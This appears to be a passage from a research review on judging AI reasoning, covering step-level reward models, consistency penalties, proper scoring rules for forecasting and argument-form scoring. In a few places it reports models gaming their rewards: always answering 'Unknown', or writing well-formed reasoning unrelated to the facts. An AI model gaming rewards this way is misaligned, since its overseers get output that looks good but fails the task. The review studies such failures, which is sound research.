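In the problem about the theatre with 25 rows of 12 seats, 40 of them empty, a solution might begin with the mistake 25 × 12 = 290. A capable model completing the solution may recheck the multiplication, correct it to 300 and reach the right answer of 260 people. If it does so in 6 of 8 continuations, the wrong step scores 0.75. A continuation also counts as a success if it reaches 260 through a second mistake that cancels the first.

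A sound step can score 0 if the remaining work is too hard for the completing model. Suppose a solution to an olympiad problem opens with the right idea, but all 8 continuations fail. A stronger model might finish the same solution 6 times out of 8, which would give the same step 0.75. A sound step can also get a bad label by chance. If the completing model succeeds from that step 5% of the time, all of 16 continuations will fail about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44).

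The labels therefore depend on which model does the completing, and using a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. It finishes more of the hard solutions, so fewer sound steps are labelled bad, but it also repairs more mistakes, so more flawed steps are labelled good. Pisano and Navigli say that Math-Shepherd evaluates "utility rather than intrinsic correctness".

They also trained judges on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,500 mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. A judge has to find that step or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which stays low if either is low. The judge they trained on Math-Shepherd scored 30.4 out of 100, and the one they trained on PRM800K from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored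 60.6.

The Math-Shepherd judge scored so badly because it accepted almost everything. On the competition problems of Omni-MATH, it correctly passed 96.7% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Lenient labels are a likely cause. Xiong and colleagues applied the rule that a step is good if at least one completion from it succeeds, using a completing model of only 1.5 billion parameters, and 70.2% of the steps were labelled good.

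### Correcting the labels

One correction is to have another model judge the step directly. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, Zhenru Zhang and others labelled steps from sampled continuations, had a language model judge the same steps, and filtered the labels by whether the two methods agreed. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench in Pisano and Navigli's comparison, and it started from the same base model as the judge that scored 30.4. Its training data is large and not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the filtering. A model that judges the step directly can catch a wrong multiplication no matter how often the completing model recovers from it. But this depends on the judging model's mathematical ability, so the labels no longer come from the answer key alone.

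Yuyang Ding and others instead developed SCAN, a method that automatically detects and corrects noisy labels, according to the survey of process reward models by Zheng and colleagues. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LSR-Ben* that a 7-billion-parameter SCAN judge scored 64.7 on ProcessBench.

StepWiser, by Xiong and colleagues, changed both the labels and the judge. Some of its labelling rules compare the completing model's success rate before a step with its success rate afterwards. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed before a step and 4 of 16 after it. Math-Shepherd's rule would label the step good because some continuations still succeed. One StepWiser rule divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and labels the step good only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, for example 0.8. Here the ratio is 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33, so the step is labelled bad. Another rule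 starts with the success rate after the step and adjusts it up or down based on the change in the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed.

Comparing the two scores removes some of the effect of a problem's difficulty, since the same model has to finish the same problem from both points. The comparison misses mistakes that the completing model nearly always repairs, because the ratio stays close to 1. It also does not help with problems the model cannot solve at all. Xiong and colleagues dropped every problem on which the model's 16 initial answers were all wrong or all right, which excluded these problems and the easiest ones.

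The StepWiser judge writes an analysis of a step before giving its verdict. In training it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Xiong and colleagues also changed where steps begin and end, because splitting a solution at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. This reduced the average number of steps in the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions from 9.9 to 6.8. They trained the judge on equal numbers of good and bad steps so that it could not do well by approving most of them.

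The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench when trained on labels from the rule that accounts for the chance of at least one success, and 53.8 with labels from Math-Shepherd's rule. An ordinary classifier, which gives a verdict without writing an analysis, scored 39.7 and 38.9 after training on the same two sets of labels. The better labels therefore added 8 points for the judge and less than 1 for the classifier. In a further test with the ratio rule, the judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 when it had to answer without writing an analysis. It fell by the same amount when good and bad steps were out of balance.

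Most of the improvement thus seems to come from how the judge learns. It is given the step but not the continuations, so it cannot predict which labels are wrong by chance, and these random errors may partly cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors would not cancel out, so if the completing model always recovers from a certain kind of mistake, the judge can learn that the mistake is harmless.

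The judge also helped a model while it solved problems. The policy wrote one step at a time, the judge checked each one, and the policy rewrote a rejected step up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 73.3% to 79.0%. The judge had started from the same model as the policy.

### Modelling mistakes and repairs

Gan and colleagues made recovery part of the judge itself. For each step *t*, their judge estimates the probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability β that it repairs an invalid one. The probability *p* that the solution is valid after step *t* is then

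*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the judge gives the step 25 × 12 = 290 a 90% chance of breaking the solution, which lowers *p* from 1 to 0.1. The next step corrects the multiplication. If β is 0.8 and α is 0.05 for this step, *p* rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82. The wrong step keeps its low score, but the solution still gets credit for the correction.

This lets a judge learn from both human labels, which train its estimates at individual steps, and known final answers, which train its estimate at the end, which depends on all the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and added three solutions labelled only by outcome for each solution with step labels. Their judge scored 65.8 on ProcessBench with both kinds of data, 58.3 with the human labels alone and 56.2 with the outcomes alone.

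They then used several judges as reward models. A judge's scores counted only when every answer the policy had written to a question was wrong, because a reward based on the final answer gives all such answers the same score. Without a judge, training raised the policy's average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. Accuracy after training was 59.0% with a judge trained only on human step labels, 63.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and highest, at 65.4%, with the judge that models repairs.

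That last improvement is less solid than the average suggests, because all of it comes from AIME, a competition for strong American school students, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five benchmarks together, the policy did slightly worse than with no judge (70.7% against 70.9%). These results give little reason to think that step ratings add much to a reliable check of the final answer, at least in mathematics and when the ratings are used this sparingly.

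### Exact labels from a planner

Pisano and Navigli found a way to label reasoning steps without annotators or a model that completes partial solutions. They used planning problems, in which an agent must get from a starting state to a goal using permitted actions. PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) describes these problems formally enough for a program called a planner to compute the shortest solution from any state. Each action counts as a reasoning step and gets one of five rewards.

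| Reward | What the action does | An illustration: pushing boxes in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Breaks the rules | Pushing a box through a wall |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner it can never leave |
| 0.5 | Forces the agent to return to an earlier state | Stepping away from a box and having to step back |
| 0.75 | Is permitted but not on any shortest route | Taking a detour |
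| 1 | Is on a shortest route | Making the best push |

Pisano and Navigli generated about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems of 11 types and translated them into English with templates. The labels are exact by construction, so an action that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25 whether or not a model would have detected this. The templates produce stilted text, so the researchers mixed the new data with PRM800K or Math-Shepherd.

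Adding the planning data raised the Math-Shepherd judge's score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0 and the PRM800K judge's from 60.6 to 62.9. The gains were larger outside mathematics. On the biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic questions of the MR-Ben benchmark, the Math-Shepherd judge's average rose from 4.6 to 18.4 and the PRM800K judge's from 27.6 to 33.5. Pisano and Navigli read 100 examples and thought the judges had also become better at catching badly set-up problems, such as those with an invalid assumption. They suggest that planning problems teach a judge to check whether the conditions for a step hold.

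So judges can learn something general from step labels in an artificial world. The size of the effect is uncertain, because adding planning data also gave the judges many more examples, and no judge was trained with the same amount of extra data from another source. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the strongest judge before the planning data was added, gained only 3.6 points outside mathematics. Scores there also remained low, with no average above 36.

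### Do step judges work outside mathematics?

LSR-Ben, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests this more broadly. It has 3,595 solutions, written by 15 models, to problems in four sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science) and five kinds of logical reasoning. As in ProcessBench, the judge has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

Making the benchmark required a lot of human knowledge. Three annotators examined each solution, and those who worked on the sciences had a degree in the subject. They could skip a solution if they felt they knew too little, and they exchanged reasons when they disagreed. All three agree on 76.4% of the solutions in the final dataset. The project discarded about 15% of the material, mostly because the annotators reached no majority or had approved a solution with a wrong answer. Each annotation took around ten minutes,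 about as long as an LMCA rating.

Sun and colleagues tested 13 process reward models and 11 general language models that were only prompted to find the error. The table shows a selection.

| Judge | Source of its step labels | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 7B | Continuations, with noise removed | 64.7 | 19.8 |
| FoVer, 7B | Formal verification tools | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Continuations and a model judge | 73.5 | 26.5 |
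| The same with planning data, 7B | As above, and a planner | 73.6 | 28.8 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | A model judge, in several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Continuations and a model judge | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (prompt only) | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | None (prompt only) | 83.4 | 63.8 |

Every judge in the table scores lower on LSR-Ben, including the general models, so some of the drop must be because the benchmark is harder. But most of the specialised judges drop further, by between 28 and 47 points, compared with 25 for Qwen3-8B and 20 for Gemini-3.8-flash. The exception is VersaPRM, which drops by only 17. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with 7 billion parameters scores 14 points higher than the general model Qwen3-8B in mathematics, but 8 points lower in science and logic. The comparison is imperfect because the two models come from different generations, but it suggests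 that training on mathematical steps mostly teaches a judge to rate mathematical steps.

Missing knowledge explains part of this, because a judge trained using mathematical answer keys gets no practice in recognising false statements about, for example, enzymes. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that the four best process reward models missed, on average, 67.2% of factual errors about the subject or the world and 50.5% of logical errors. The four best general models missed 28.9% and 25.1% respectively.

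It cannot be the whole explanation, since the specialised judges also miss half of the logical errors. They do worst on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely cause of something. Logical errors make up 94.5% of the errors there, yet the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 8.5 and the 7-billion one 3.9, while the general model DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 71.4. A more likely reason is that most of the specialised judges were not trained on labelled steps from this form of reasoning. VersaPRM, whose training covered several subjects, scored 40.0 on the abductive problems despite being mediocre at mathematics.

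### Process rewards that taught no deduction

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a more complete failure. Liu, Dhole and colleagues wanted small models to draw a conclusion only when it follows from the information given. In one task, a model has to work out the price of a dish from a list of comparisons, such as that two crab cakes cost 12 dollars more than two burritos. In half the cases a necessary comparison is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other task, the model says whether a conclusion follows from a chain of if-then rules.

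The researchers tried many ways of rewarding individual steps. They divided the reasoning by sentence, line or explicit marker. They took rewards from a model judge, a program that matched intermediate values such as prices, and measures of the model's own uncertainty. They also varied how the step rewards combined with the reward for the answer. They report that none of these methods gave a useful signal on either task for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, but they give no figures. They think suitable step rewards are very hard to design, and that a reward that looks plausible for algebra does not suit logic.

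Another possible reason is that the models were too weak to start with. Before training, they solved at most 0.7% of the price problems that had a solution. With a reward for the final answer alone, all three learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half of the problems. Placing a correct solution among the model's own attempts at each problem raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3% accuracy and the other two to 61% and 66%. When the models instead trained on easier price problems first, without seeing correct solutions and still with a reward for the final answer alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 97.1% and the 3-billion one 94.1%, but the smallest model still answered "Unknown" every time. The experiment is weak evidence about what step rewards could do for a more capable model.

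Liu and colleagues do not list labels from sampled continuations among the rewards they tried, but such labels would probably have failed too. If each continuation from the beginning of a price problem had a 0.7% chance of success, all 16 would fail about 89% of the time. On a problem whose answer is "Unknown", a model that always writes "Unknown" succeeds from every step, even a bad one. Similarly, if the completing model merely guesses on a yes-or-no question, the chance that all 16 continuations are wrong is 1 in 65,536, so practically every step would count as good under Math-Shepherd's rule.

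### The need for an answer key

Math-Shepherd's formula can score a step only if someone has already worked out the answer to the problem. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about checkable rewards in general, which people still influence through the answer or test attached to each task. Because the method relies on an answer key instead of the rater's knowledge, a developer who cannot follow a proof can still get its steps rated if someone else has supplied the final answer. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, had to discard every problem whose reference answer their checking program could not verify.

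Conceptual questions have no answer key. For example, one LMCA position is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A model could write eight continuations of an argument about this position, but a program would have no known answer to compare their conclusions with. If an expert supplied her own conclusion as the answer, steps would earn credit for leading to her opinion, and a good argument for the opposite view would score close to 0.

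## Can rationality be scored without knowing the subject?

A program can check some parts of rationality with no knowledge of the subject. It can find contradictions among a model's probabilities and, given a record of what happened, test whether those probabilities are calibrated. Other programs rate the form of an argument, such as whether evidence leads up to a claim. Checks for contradiction need neither an expert rater nor an answer key, so they work even on conceptual questions. But a model can score well on any of these measures and still be badly wrong.

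### Contradictory probabilities

Suppose one copy of a model puts the chance that two countries will sign a certain treaty by 2035 at 20%, and another copy puts the chance that they will sign it by then and keep to it for ten years at 30%. These answers break the rule that P(A) must be at least P(A and B). A program can detect that at least one is wrong by comparing the two numbers, but the comparison doesn't show which answer to change.

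ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), part of Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies such tests to conceptual questions. Models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which concern either numerical probabilities or a model's preference rankings. After automated checks, the researchers checked and approved 567 of them by hand, and only those count towards the index. In August 2026, even the best models were well short of perfect consistency.

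A constraint is only useful if it is correct, and checking that it is can require some knowledge of the subject. Anyone can see that "A and B" implies A, but it may take a philosopher to say whether one moral theory implies another. Still, an expert only has to check each constraint once, and developers can then apply it to any number of models.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, we cannot by default trust its reasoning about them. But a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that gives probability 1 to the Earth being flat and 0 to its not being flat is perfectly consistent. In fact, a model can pass every consistency test of its probabilities by choosing one complete story about the world and giving probability 1 to everything that is true in the story and 0 to everything else, even if the story is entirely false.

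### Training on violations of the axioms

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising a model during training whenever its answers violate an axiom of rational belief or choice. The size of the penalty is based on bets against the model that use its probabilities as fair prices. If the model gives a 20% probability that some countries will sign a treaty, and 30% that they will sign it and keep to it, a bettor can exploit the inconsistency. He buys a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays a dollar if they sign, and sells it a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if they sign and keep to the treaty. If they do both, the two payouts cancel out. If they sign and then break the treaty, he collects a dollar, and if they never sign, neither ticket pays. He gains at least 10 cents whatever happens, so the bets form a Dutch book.

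Andrews' penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. Here the profit is 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the penalty is 0.05. A computer can find this number efficiently even for a large set of related events, and nobody needs to know which events will happen.

The proposal rests on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective would explain it, such as a probability distribution or a utility function (a measure of how desirable each outcome is). The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, exists against a set of probabilities exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. If the penalty fell to zero on a set of questions, one consistent view of the world would therefore fit all the model's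 answers to them.

A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat does the same for choices. Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs 1 dollar and coffee 2, it buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for 8 dollars, so each choice suggests that it prefers the combination it bought. No utility function on which more is better can explain both choices. Andrews would measure the violation by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here that is 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

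He also describes a version that tests beliefs and preferences together, because a model could have coherent probabilities and consistent tastes but still fail to act on those probabilities. This version uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about how a person divides money among investments that pay off in different circumstances.

None of these theorems guarantees that the model's beliefs are accurate or its aims good. They establish that some objective explains the answers, and usually many do. Andrews acknowledges this and wants the penalties only to supplement other training signals. The choice of axioms also matters. For example, the strictest version penalises a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would consider sensible caution.

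The paper reports no experiments, so we don't yet know whether the penalty would improve a model's reasoning or just teach it to give consistent numbers. Andrews does cite encouraging work by others. In one study, researchers read event probabilities out of a model's internal states under the constraint that P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1. These probabilities were more coherent and better calibrated.

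### Why honest forecasts score best

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with what happens, so it can detect a model that assigns high probability to a false story. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is (*q* − *y*)² for a forecast probability *q*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

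Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is 70%. If she reports 0.7, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she plays safe with 0.5, she also gets 0.25. In general, when she believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

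Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

We can also use the Brier score to measure the benefit of removing a contradiction. Take the contradictory forecasts of 0.2 for signing the treaty and 0.3 for signing and keeping to it. Changing both to 0.25 lowers the sum of their Brier scores whatever the countries do: from 1.13 to 1.125 if they sign and keep to the treaty, from 0.73 to 0.625 if they sign and break it, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if they never sign. This improvement requires no knowledge of treaties, but in two of the three cases it is only 0.005.

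A model can also be calibrated without being coherent. If 27% of the events in a set of questions happen, a model that always answers 27% is perfectly calibrated on that set. But it would also give 27% to each event *not* happening, when the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

### Training on resolved questions

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used proper scoring rules as rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that forecasts events and receives the negative of its Brier score as its reward. One version of the reward gives −0.25 to an answer with no readable probability, the same as an answer of 50%.

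Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether a coming report would show that American consumer prices had risen by at least 4%. The model was given only information from before a cutoff date, and the events resolved 7 to 90 days later. The reward depended on the model's final probability and the outcome, and nothing in the training rated the reasoning. The table gives results on 965 other questions for the untrained model and for two of the five scoring rules the researchers compared. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

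| | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier reward | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Training with the Brier reward halved the calibration error but raised the AUC by less than 0.03. The model got much better at setting the overall level of its probabilities, but only a little better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Part of what it learned may have been just that most events in these questions did not happen. Only about 28% did, and the trained models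 gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. With the logarithmic reward, the model reached nearly the same Brier score with less than half as much text, so the longer reasoning added little accuracy.

A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecast that matches the true probability, but a training algorithm can undo this incentive. The widely used method described earlier can do so because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the model tries two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.08. If it does not, 0.7 scores better by 0.32. On average 0.7 scores better, because 0.3 × 0.32 is more than 0.7 × 0.08. But after the division, the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. Since 0.9 is the better forecast 70% of the time, training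 pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

Other researchers have added calibration to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer was right. The reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

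where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence gets only −0.01. It might seem that the model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and saying so. But if an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports this honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the answer most likely to be right is always the best choice. This would fail with the logarithmic rule. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then expect 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence would get 0.

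On questions that require combining facts from several passages, this reward left the model's accuracy nearly unchanged (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone) and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The benefit partly carried over to six datasets the model had not trained on, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. Training on correctness alone had therefore made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

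Combining the Brier score with a reward for accuracy seems to help with forecasting too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions with short answers rather than yes or no. With the Brier score alone, a low-confidence answer earned nearly the same reward whether it was right or wrong, so the model learned little from hard questions. Adding the accuracy reward produced more correct answers with an equally good Brier score.

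### What forecasts can teach

Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within three months. A model that advises on a treaty needs to consider consequences decades ahead, which is too long to wait for a reward. Training on past events avoids the wait, but it works only if the model does not already know what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining text, and recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training.

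Forecast scores also depend on knowledge. On the question about consumer prices, a model that has learned last month's figure has an advantage over one that reasons better but has not. Giving every model the same news articles reduces this advantage without removing it, because models still differ in their knowledge of economics and politics. A single outcome is also a noisy measure of the reasoning behind a forecast, as with the careful forecaster who gave a bill a 10% chance and saw it pass. Over thousands of questions this noise averages out, but many conceptual questions never resolve.

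Some researchers have tried to do without outcomes by rewarding a model's own confidence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had small models write ten solutions to each problem, then trained them to prefer the solutions whose answers they gave with the most confidence. Confidence was measured by how far the probability of each chosen token (a word or part of a word) exceeded that of the runner-up. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.6% for one model and from 85.6% to 88.1% for another. But taking the most confident of ten answers, with no training, gave 58.5% and 89.2%, so the training mainly removed the need to write ten answers. Calibration improved slightly for the first model and got slightly worse for the second. The method can only reinforce answers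 a model already tends to favour, and it would give a high reward to a wrong answer if the model was confident in it.

### Scoring the form of an argument

In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) present a Dimension-level Reward Model, which scores reasoning for confidence, relevance and coherence without access to the right answer. Confidence is the probability a model gave to the words it wrote. Relevance measures how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the final answer. Coherence covers logical consistency, fluency and general quality. The researchers had models write 20 answers to each question and trained them to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

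For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, rose from 39.6% to 48.4%, compared with 43.4% after training on pairs of right and wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 31.3% to 35.9%, compared with 32.8% after training on right and wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, using the score alone as the reward lowered the same model's accuracy on MATH500 slightly, to 38.0%, but combining the score with known answers raised it to 45.4%.

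However, these gains are weak evidence on whether a judge can do without knowledge of the subject. The coherence score, which has 0.7 of the total weight, comes from a reward model with 70 billion parameters that reads the whole text and may well know the subject. When Wang and colleagues used the scores to pick one of Llama's answers to each question, a random pick was right 67.2% of the time. Picking by confidence alone lowered this to 65.4%, while relevance alone raised it to 72.3% and coherence alone to 78.55%. Using all three gave 78.57%, so the method's ability to recognise right answers comes almost entirely from the large reward model. Combining the scores may still be useful in training, because Wang and colleagues found that training on any single score helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

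*TRACE* (2026) describes a judge that really does look only at form. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments, in which data support a claim, a warrant explains why they support it, and backing supports the warrant. A small model labels each sentence with these parts or with others such as a qualifier ("probably"), a rebuttal or a remark that monitors progress ("wait, I need to check this"). The score is

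0.7 × (share of well-formed sentences) + 0.3 × ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

where a sentence can also count as partly well-formed. Moving from data to a claim is a good transition, and moving from one qualifier to another is a bad one.

Across 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried all the possible sets of good and bad transitions and kept those that correlated best with accuracy. Models also tend to hesitate more on harder benchmarks, so the score may partly measure difficulty. Within each group of subjects, right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones on average.

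The score also conflicts with calibration, because a plain claim counts as fully well-formed but a claim with "probably" in it gets half credit. One model gave a wrong but well-ordered answer to a chemistry question and scored 0.86, while another reached the correct psychiatric diagnosis hesitantly and scored 0.42.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.8% before training, 77.9% after training with rewards for correct answers and length, and 84.7% when the researchers added the TRACE score to those rewards. But training still needed the known answers. With the TRACE score as the only reward, the model's output shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. With rewards for the TRACE score and length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the facts.

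### Fallacies that look like good reasoning

People make predictable mistakes even in logic, which seems the part of reasoning most likely to need no knowledge of the subject. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace, but Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true. This fallacy has the form that TRACE rewards, in which data lead to a confident claim.

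Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, gave 38 models 383 problems designed to provoke such fallacies. They set the problems in invented subjects, such as the properties of alchemical substances, so that knowledge could not help, and a program checked whether each conclusion followed. Stronger models, meaning those whose answers people more often preferred to other models' answers, were not correct more often. But among the wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy rose with model strength (a rank correlation of 0.36).

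The researchers found no significant relation between a model's strength and its total number of fallacies. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and those that reason at length before answering were limited to 2,400 tokens of reasoning, so later models may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about human raters, who are likely to miss a model's remaining mistakes if those are the ones people find natural.

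A program that checks logic would catch these fallacies, and some can be caught without working out the right answer. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's became correct answers. The order makes no difference to what follows from the premises, so a model that changes its answer has contradicted itself. Andrews suggests giving a model the same problem in different words and penalising this kind of inconsistency.

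### What still needs an expert

A program cannot check most arguments about conceptual questions as written, because people leave out premises and disagree about how much each consideration matters. For example, no future event will settle whether selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A program could detect a contradiction if a model accepted a view on which the two acts are very different and also gave a 90% chance that they are morally similar. But the model could resolve the contradiction by dropping either belief, and the program cannot tell which one the model should drop.

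Checks of coherence and calibration can therefore replace some work that experts would do slowly or badly, such as comparing thousands of probabilities or noticing that a model is overconfident. Developers could combine penalties for failing these checks with expert ratings. But neither the checks nor the form of an argument can replace those ratings. The bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia was clear and concise, but its central claim was false.

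## Must a model be able to solve a problem to judge an answer to it?

A model can catch some mistakes in answers it could not have written. But models that solve more problems are usually better judges, and in a detailed 2026 experiment, training with a judge much weaker than the policy barely improved the policy. Checking an answer's form and consistency often misses false claims, so the judge has to recognize them itself, or someone has to supply the knowledge it lacks.

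### Checking and producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Models benefit in a similar way when they can see possible answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from mathematics and engineering whose answers are formulas or other mathematical objects, and removed the options. The accuracy of OpenAI's model o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some of the drop must come from the models no longer being able to guess among the options. But in one example from the paper, Qwen3-235B had used the options to work backwards to the conditions the answer had to meet, and without the options it made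 false assumptions.

In other cases, a judge needs the insight that the answer lacks. One problem asks for an interval certain to contain the lowest energy of a chain of 100 spins (roughly, tiny magnets). It supplies an approximate energy of −44.28 and states that such approximations never fall below the true value, so the lowest energy is at most −44.28. A model's answer overlooked this and gave −44.19 as the upper end of the interval. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters retraced the answer's steps, found that they led to the stated interval, and approved the answer. A judge with 32 billion parameters recognised that the approximate energy is itself an upper limit, which the answer had missed, and rejected it.

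### Redoing, checking and comparing

A judge can redo the work, check individual steps, or compare the answer with material that someone else supplies. On the problem about the theatre audience, a judge that redoes the work calculates 260 and rejects any solution with a different final answer. This works only if the judge can solve the problem.

*S²R* (2025), a paper on teaching models to verify and correct their own work, reports that models asked to check an answer tend to solve the problem again, even when prompted not to. Solving again generally gave more accurate verdicts than checking without solving, but it was biased towards approval. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 91% of right answers this way and rejected only 57% of wrong ones. One likely reason is that a model that makes a mistake once will often make it again. On a conceptual question, solving again means taking a position, so the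 judge will tend to favour arguments for that position.

Checking a single step can take much less knowledge. In a formal proof, a step may use only a premise, an assumption currently in force or an earlier result. Suppose a proof assumes that *n* is even, drops the assumption, and later relies on it. A checker can find this mistake by going through the list of available statements, without knowing how to prove the theorem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this type of error in proofs that models wrote in a simple formal notation. When stronger models failed, their first error was more often a logical one like this than a notation error, although they failed too rarely for a detailed analysis.

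When reasoning is written in ordinary prose, a judge first has to work out what the steps are. Checking those steps also won't reveal a missing consideration. For example, a judge that checks only the steps of the critique about IVF and deafness will miss the known objections to person-affecting views.

A judge given a reference answer decides whether the answer it is judging is the same as the reference. Reference answers, rubrics and rated examples can all give a judge knowledge it lacks, and they are easier to assess once we know how well judges do without them.

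### Better solvers are usually better judges

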